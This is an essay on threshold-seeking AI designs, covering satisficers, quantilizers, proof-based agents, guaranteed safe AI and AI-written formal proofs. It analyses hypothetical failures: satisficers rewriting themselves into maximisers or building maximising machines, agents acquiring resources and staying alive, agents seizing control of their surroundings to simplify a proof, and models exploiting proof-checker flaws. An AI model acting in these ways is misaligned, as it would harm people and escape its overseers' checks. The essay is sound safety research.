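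Whether seeking a threshold makes an agent safer depends on what the threshold is for. It can be the agent's goal, so that the agent has no preference for utility beyond it. It can also be a condition for acting, so that the agent may still prefer more utility but acts only with a proof that it will reach the threshold. Or it can be part of a report to an overseer, who checks the proof and decides what to do. Modal UDT uses thresholds only as a condition for acting, and it tries the highest one first, so it aims as high as any maximiser.

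### The case for an agent that is content

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, describes the appeal of a threshold as a goal, using an agent that values paperclips. A maximiser tries to turn everything it can reach into paperclips. If its utility stops rising at some number, it makes that many and then keeps counting them, because each count makes it slightly more certain that it has enough. A satisficer with a target of 9 is satisfied once it is 90% sure that it has built 10, and has no reason to turn everything into paperclips or to keep counting.

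Maximising is dangerous mainly because the objective probably leaves out something people care about, and the agent may destroy it in pursuit of the maximum. Usually only one policy, or a few nearly equivalent ones, maximises a given objective, but many policies meet a moderate target. A designer can then choose among them on other grounds, such as how much they change the world.

Aspiration-based designs develop this idea. In the simplest version, the agent must hit a target for the average result exactly, whereas a satisficer could exceed it. Suppose the target is 4 apples on average. The agent can walk to the market, which always gets it there in time, or take public transport, which does so with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

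| Plan | Average number of apples | Chance of coming home with none |
|---|---|---|
| Walk and buy two packs | 6 | 0 |
| Walk, then buy one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Take public transport and buy two packs | 4 | 1/3 |

A satisficer with a threshold of 4 could follow any of these plans, but the aspiration-based agent can follow only the last two. A second criterion, such as keeping the result predictable, then favours walking.

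If its model of the world is correct, the agent can always hit a target average that lies between the lowest and highest averages any policy achieves. At each step, it picks one action that would leave it at or below the target and another that would leave it at or above the target, then randomises between them so that the average equals the target. It then sets a new target for the situation it reaches.

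The proof that this is possible also shows why the target is not enough to make an agent safe. An agent could hit any feasible average by randomising once between the policy with the highest result and the one with the lowest. If its task were to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, it could choose randomly between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with probabilities that gave the right temperature on average. Safety therefore has to come entirely from the extra criteria for choosing among the policies that meet the target.

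Researchers who study these designs also assume that programmers write the decision procedure by hand and keep it separate from the model of the world. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to an agent built as a single large neural network that learns both together.

### What a bare threshold permits

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an example of how little a threshold rules out. An agent has a plan worth 10¹⁶ units of utility and accepts anything with an expected utility of at least 2 × 10¹⁵. It may then randomise among carrying out the plan, doing nothing and causing a disaster.

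Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 and the disaster is worth −10¹⁶. The agent could carry out the plan with probability 50%, do nothing with probability 20% and cause the disaster with probability 30%:

*0.5 × 10¹⁶ + 0.2 × 0 − 0.3 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵.*

This meets the threshold exactly, so the agent has no reason to reject this lottery, though it has no particular reason to prefer it to the plan. Raising the threshold to 9 × 10¹⁵ still allows a 5% chance of disaster. To exclude the disaster altogether, the designer would have to set the threshold at 10¹⁶, which would make the agent a maximiser.

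The lottery passes because the threshold applies to an average. The original threshold agent needs a proof that U() is at least t however chance turns out. The lottery fails that test, since doing nothing yields 0, but the plan also fails if it has even a tiny chance of going wrong. An agent in an uncertain world may therefore have to choose between a threshold on averages, which permits gambles, and a threshold on every case, which it can rarely certify.

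Armstrong's readers found a similar gap. An agent that needs an expected total of at least 9 paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is 10. One reader suggested ignoring all paperclips after the ninth when calculating the average. The agent would then reject the gamble, but it would also be maximising a bounded utility function, and that kind of agent counts its paperclips obsessively.

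Requiring expected utility to stay above the threshold from then on does not help. Armstrong argues that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because its expectation could never fall if it received no more information.

### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

The main claim of Armstrong's post is that a satisficer that can rewrite itself is about as dangerous as a maximiser:

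1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes does not.
2. So, unless others penalise maximisers, the expected utility is at least as high if the agent becomes a maximiser as if it stays a satisficer.
3. If the satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, then becoming a maximiser and letting the maximiser handle the details also reaches it.
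4. The strategy may be complicated, whereas the rewrite may be simple for an agent that already improves its own code.
5. The satisficer may therefore take the rewrite as the easier way to reach its threshold.

Readers objected that an agent gains nothing from becoming a maximiser if it already expects to reach its threshold. This seems right, so steps 1 to 3 show only that the rewrite is acceptable to the satisficer. The conclusion also depends on step 4, a claim about which acceptable option the agent finds first.

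In some cases, however, a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser. One commenter imagined a game show on which Sally, a satisficer, wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough for her, so her expected number is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximiser, she will refuse the 9, and her expected number is ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her threshold.

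An updateless satisficer would not need to rewrite itself, because it would choose its whole strategy in advance, including refusing the 9. Armstrong takes this to mean that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. Another commenter points out that it still differs from a maximiser when several strategies meet the threshold, because it can then choose among them by some other rule.

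The rewrite would be harder for a proof-based satisficer than it was for Sally, because the satisficer needs the kind of certificate that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could not supply for maximising successors. But it can approve a successor that picks its favourite among the certified actions, and that successor may aim for far more than its parent did.

A satisficer can also cause trouble without changing itself. Several commenters thought that the simplest way to get 9 paperclips might be to build a separate machine that makes as many as it can. That machine would keep making paperclips after the satisficer had its 9.

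### Keeping options open

Maximisers of many different utility functions have a reason to stay in operation and acquire resources, because both are useful for almost any purpose. A theorem extends part of this argument to satisficers. In an example game, going left leads to outcome X, and going right leads to a choice between Y and Z. The three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser picks the outcome worth 10, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the two outcomes that reach it.

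| Utilities of X, Y and Z | Chance that the maximiser goes right | Chance that the satisficer goes right |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 |

The maximiser favours going right in four cases and left in two. The satisficer has a weaker preference in the same direction, favouring right in two cases and left in none.

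In general, suppose the outcomes on the right include n separate copies of those on the left. For any utility function, at least n times as many ways of reassigning its values to the outcomes make the agent favour going right as make it favour going left. This holds for any agent whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, even one that tries to get as little utility as possible. If staying alive in a game keeps many more outcomes within reach than dying does, then for most assignments of utility all of these agents tend to stay alive, at least at first.

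The theorem gives every reassignment equal weight, although designers do not choose utility functions by randomly reassigning values to outcomes. It also assumes that the satisficer picks at random among acceptable outcomes, which a proof-based agent usually doesn't do. If a threshold agent checks going left first and can certify the payoffs, it goes left whenever X is worth at least 3, which happens in four of the six cases. A designer could therefore make the agent check harmless actions first, but would need to know which actions are harmless, and setting a threshold doesn't help identify them.

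### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

A quantilizer, a design by Jessica Taylor, limits how far an agent departs from a familiar pattern of behaviour. It starts with a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under ordinary conditions, such as when a person does the job. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to the original probabilities.

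Suppose a person would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and one of them is a disaster that scores very high on the agent's measure. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-ranked plans, so it chooses the disaster with probability 1%, compared with 0.1% for the person. A maximiser chooses the disaster with certainty if it ranks first. A satisficer also does so if the disaster is the only plan that reaches the threshold.

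The quantilizer's guarantee holds for harm of any kind. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it causes, which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses a with probability at most γ(a)/q. Therefore

*expected harm ≤ Σ γ(a)/q × c(a) = (expected harm of ordinary behaviour)/q.*

With q = 0.1, the agent causes at most ten times as much expected harm as the person would. The inequality holds for every c, so nobody has to write down what counts as harm. A threshold certificate doesn't limit unspecified harm, because it concerns only the utility function that the programmer supplied.

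The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behaviour carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, a limit of ten times that chance rules nothing out, because it exceeds 100%. The factor also grows when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Over five decisions with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions can become 10⁵ times as likely as it would be for the person. An agent could quantilize whole policies instead, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of situations, so a direct search soon becomes impractical.

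The theorem about keeping options open also covers a quantilizer whose base distribution treats all outcomes equally. A quantilizer's protection must therefore come from a base distribution that already favours safe actions.

### The threshold as a by-product of logic

A more deflationary account of why thresholds appear in a proof-based agent is that they come from the logic of material conditionals. That logic would be the same whether the agent wanted to deliver one parcel or turn every atom in the galaxy into parcels.

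A certificate doesn't show whether the programmer chose a sensible utility function. If U() counts only paperclips, a sound proof of U() ≥ 9 guarantees at least nine paperclips but doesn't limit what the agent destroys to make them. Requiring a certificate also doesn't limit how hard the agent searches for one. An agent that hasn't found a certificate may have good reason to obtain more computers and keep looking, unless its default action prevents this.

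Demanding a proof can favour drastic actions. Suppose an agent must prove that a parcel will arrive by noon in any traffic. Driving carefully usually gets it there on time, but a proof would have to cover every possible traffic jam. Closing the roads to everyone else removes most of those cases and makes the proof much shorter. A satisficer that only needed to be 90% sure would have less reason to take control of its surroundings.

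This account seems correct about thresholds as a goal, because we can infer little about what an agent wants from the form of a proof. Certificates may still be useful for safety, since many safety requirements are themselves thresholds. For example, an engineer who certifies a bridge for 40 tonnes does not need to prove that no stronger bridge was possible.

### A bound on harm as a condition for acting

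In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a programme with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification in that model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof can give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

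We can write a limit on harm as "if A() = a, then the probability of harm is at most ε". This has the same logical form as a threshold certificate, although it sets an upper limit on harm instead of a lower limit on utility. The agent can have any goal, including a maximising one, as long as it chooses only from the actions that pass.

A large benefit cannot make up for a large risk, because the limit applies to harm itself. The lottery that met the 2 × 10¹⁵ threshold would exceed the limit if ε = 0.01, since it carries a 30% chance of disaster.

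However, the risk limits for separate actions add up. If each action has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined limit is one in a thousand for 1,000 actions and 100% for a million, which guarantees nothing. A useful certificate therefore has to cover everything the agent will do over some period, including the actions of any successors it builds. The Löbian obstacle applies here too if those successors reason in the same theory.

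An independent checker gives this approach an advantage over a threshold that exists only inside the agent, because the overseer does not have to trust the program that found the proof or understand how it searched. The overseer still has to trust the checker, the world model and the specification.

### Proofs about real software

Bounded guarantees that an AI finds and a separate program checks are already being tested in software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs of this kind had previously taken experts years.

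The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test cannot rule out a crash on inputs that nobody has tried. Anthropic turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude then proved these statements, and the core of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

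EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the scope. For each of 239 test programs, the theorem is roughly this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.*

The theorem holds in a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, where the program runs in a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. The proofs do not show that the libraries are free of other bugs. Claude also found and patched bugs during the project, which took a few weeks. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for programs it could not prove safe and the proofs for those that needed no changes.

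This is a threshold claim in the sense used for agents, since it sets a minimum standard for one program without comparing it with other ways of writing the library. It has the same weakness as the null outcome that let a parent approve an idle successor. A program that ignored its input and exited at once would also satisfy the theorem. The guarantee is valuable here because people already use these libraries and know they do something useful.

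Google DeepMind has proved properties that describe more of what users want. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. One AI agent wrote the specifications with human guidance, and a team of other agents searched for the proofs. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's core checked it against the approved specification.

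The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. To know what the proofs establish, a person has to examine only those 26,000 lines, though that is still a lot to read.

In both projects, the threshold describes the result. The theorems hold whether the AI that found the proofs was a maximiser, a satisficer or neither. But the proofs are about libraries and a messaging protocol, so they don't limit what Claude or DeepMind's agents might do in another task.

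### What a checked proof leaves to trust

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal methods but wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the property they proved and list the proof's assumptions. A failed test produces a bug report that anyone can examine, but because a proof covers every case at once, one mistake in its definitions, its model of the machine or the proof checker can undermine the whole result.

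Working with compiled code removes some of these risks because the proof no longer depends on the compiler being correct, though it still depends on the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles notes that earlier landmarks such as seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, went through extensive peer review and still had bugs. He estimates that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold, which makes that kind of scrutiny much harder to maintain.

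He also mentions that when people discuss new Lean proofs, they now consider whether a language model has exploited a flaw in the checker. For a proof-based agent, such a flaw would break the basic guarantee. A search that stops at the first proof the checker accepts may return a false one, especially when a genuine proof is long or does not exist.

The specification is harder to check than the proof, because no program can compare it with what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a Claude model to formalise some of the company's code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification, the model and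 the assumptions.

Some requirements cannot be expressed in the available language. *What TLA+ can and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) responds to hopes that formal methods will solve the problems of software written by AI agents. TLA+ describes systems as sequences of states. It can express that something is true now, in the next state, in every later state or in at least one later state. For example, it can easily express the requirement that no two crossing roads ever have a green light together. These operators do not express probabilities, so a limit on the chance of harm needs a different formal language. Keles makes a related point about user interfaces. They have to suit the people who use them, and no formula defines their correctness.

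These difficulties are greater for an AI that acts outside a computer. A careful team can check its model of a RISC-V processor against a manual that specifies what the processor does with each instruction, but no manual specifies how a city's residents will react to a new delivery service or what a hostile government will do with a drug design. A proof that the probability of harm is below one in a million would hold only in the world model, and the chance that the model is badly wrong could easily be much larger than that.
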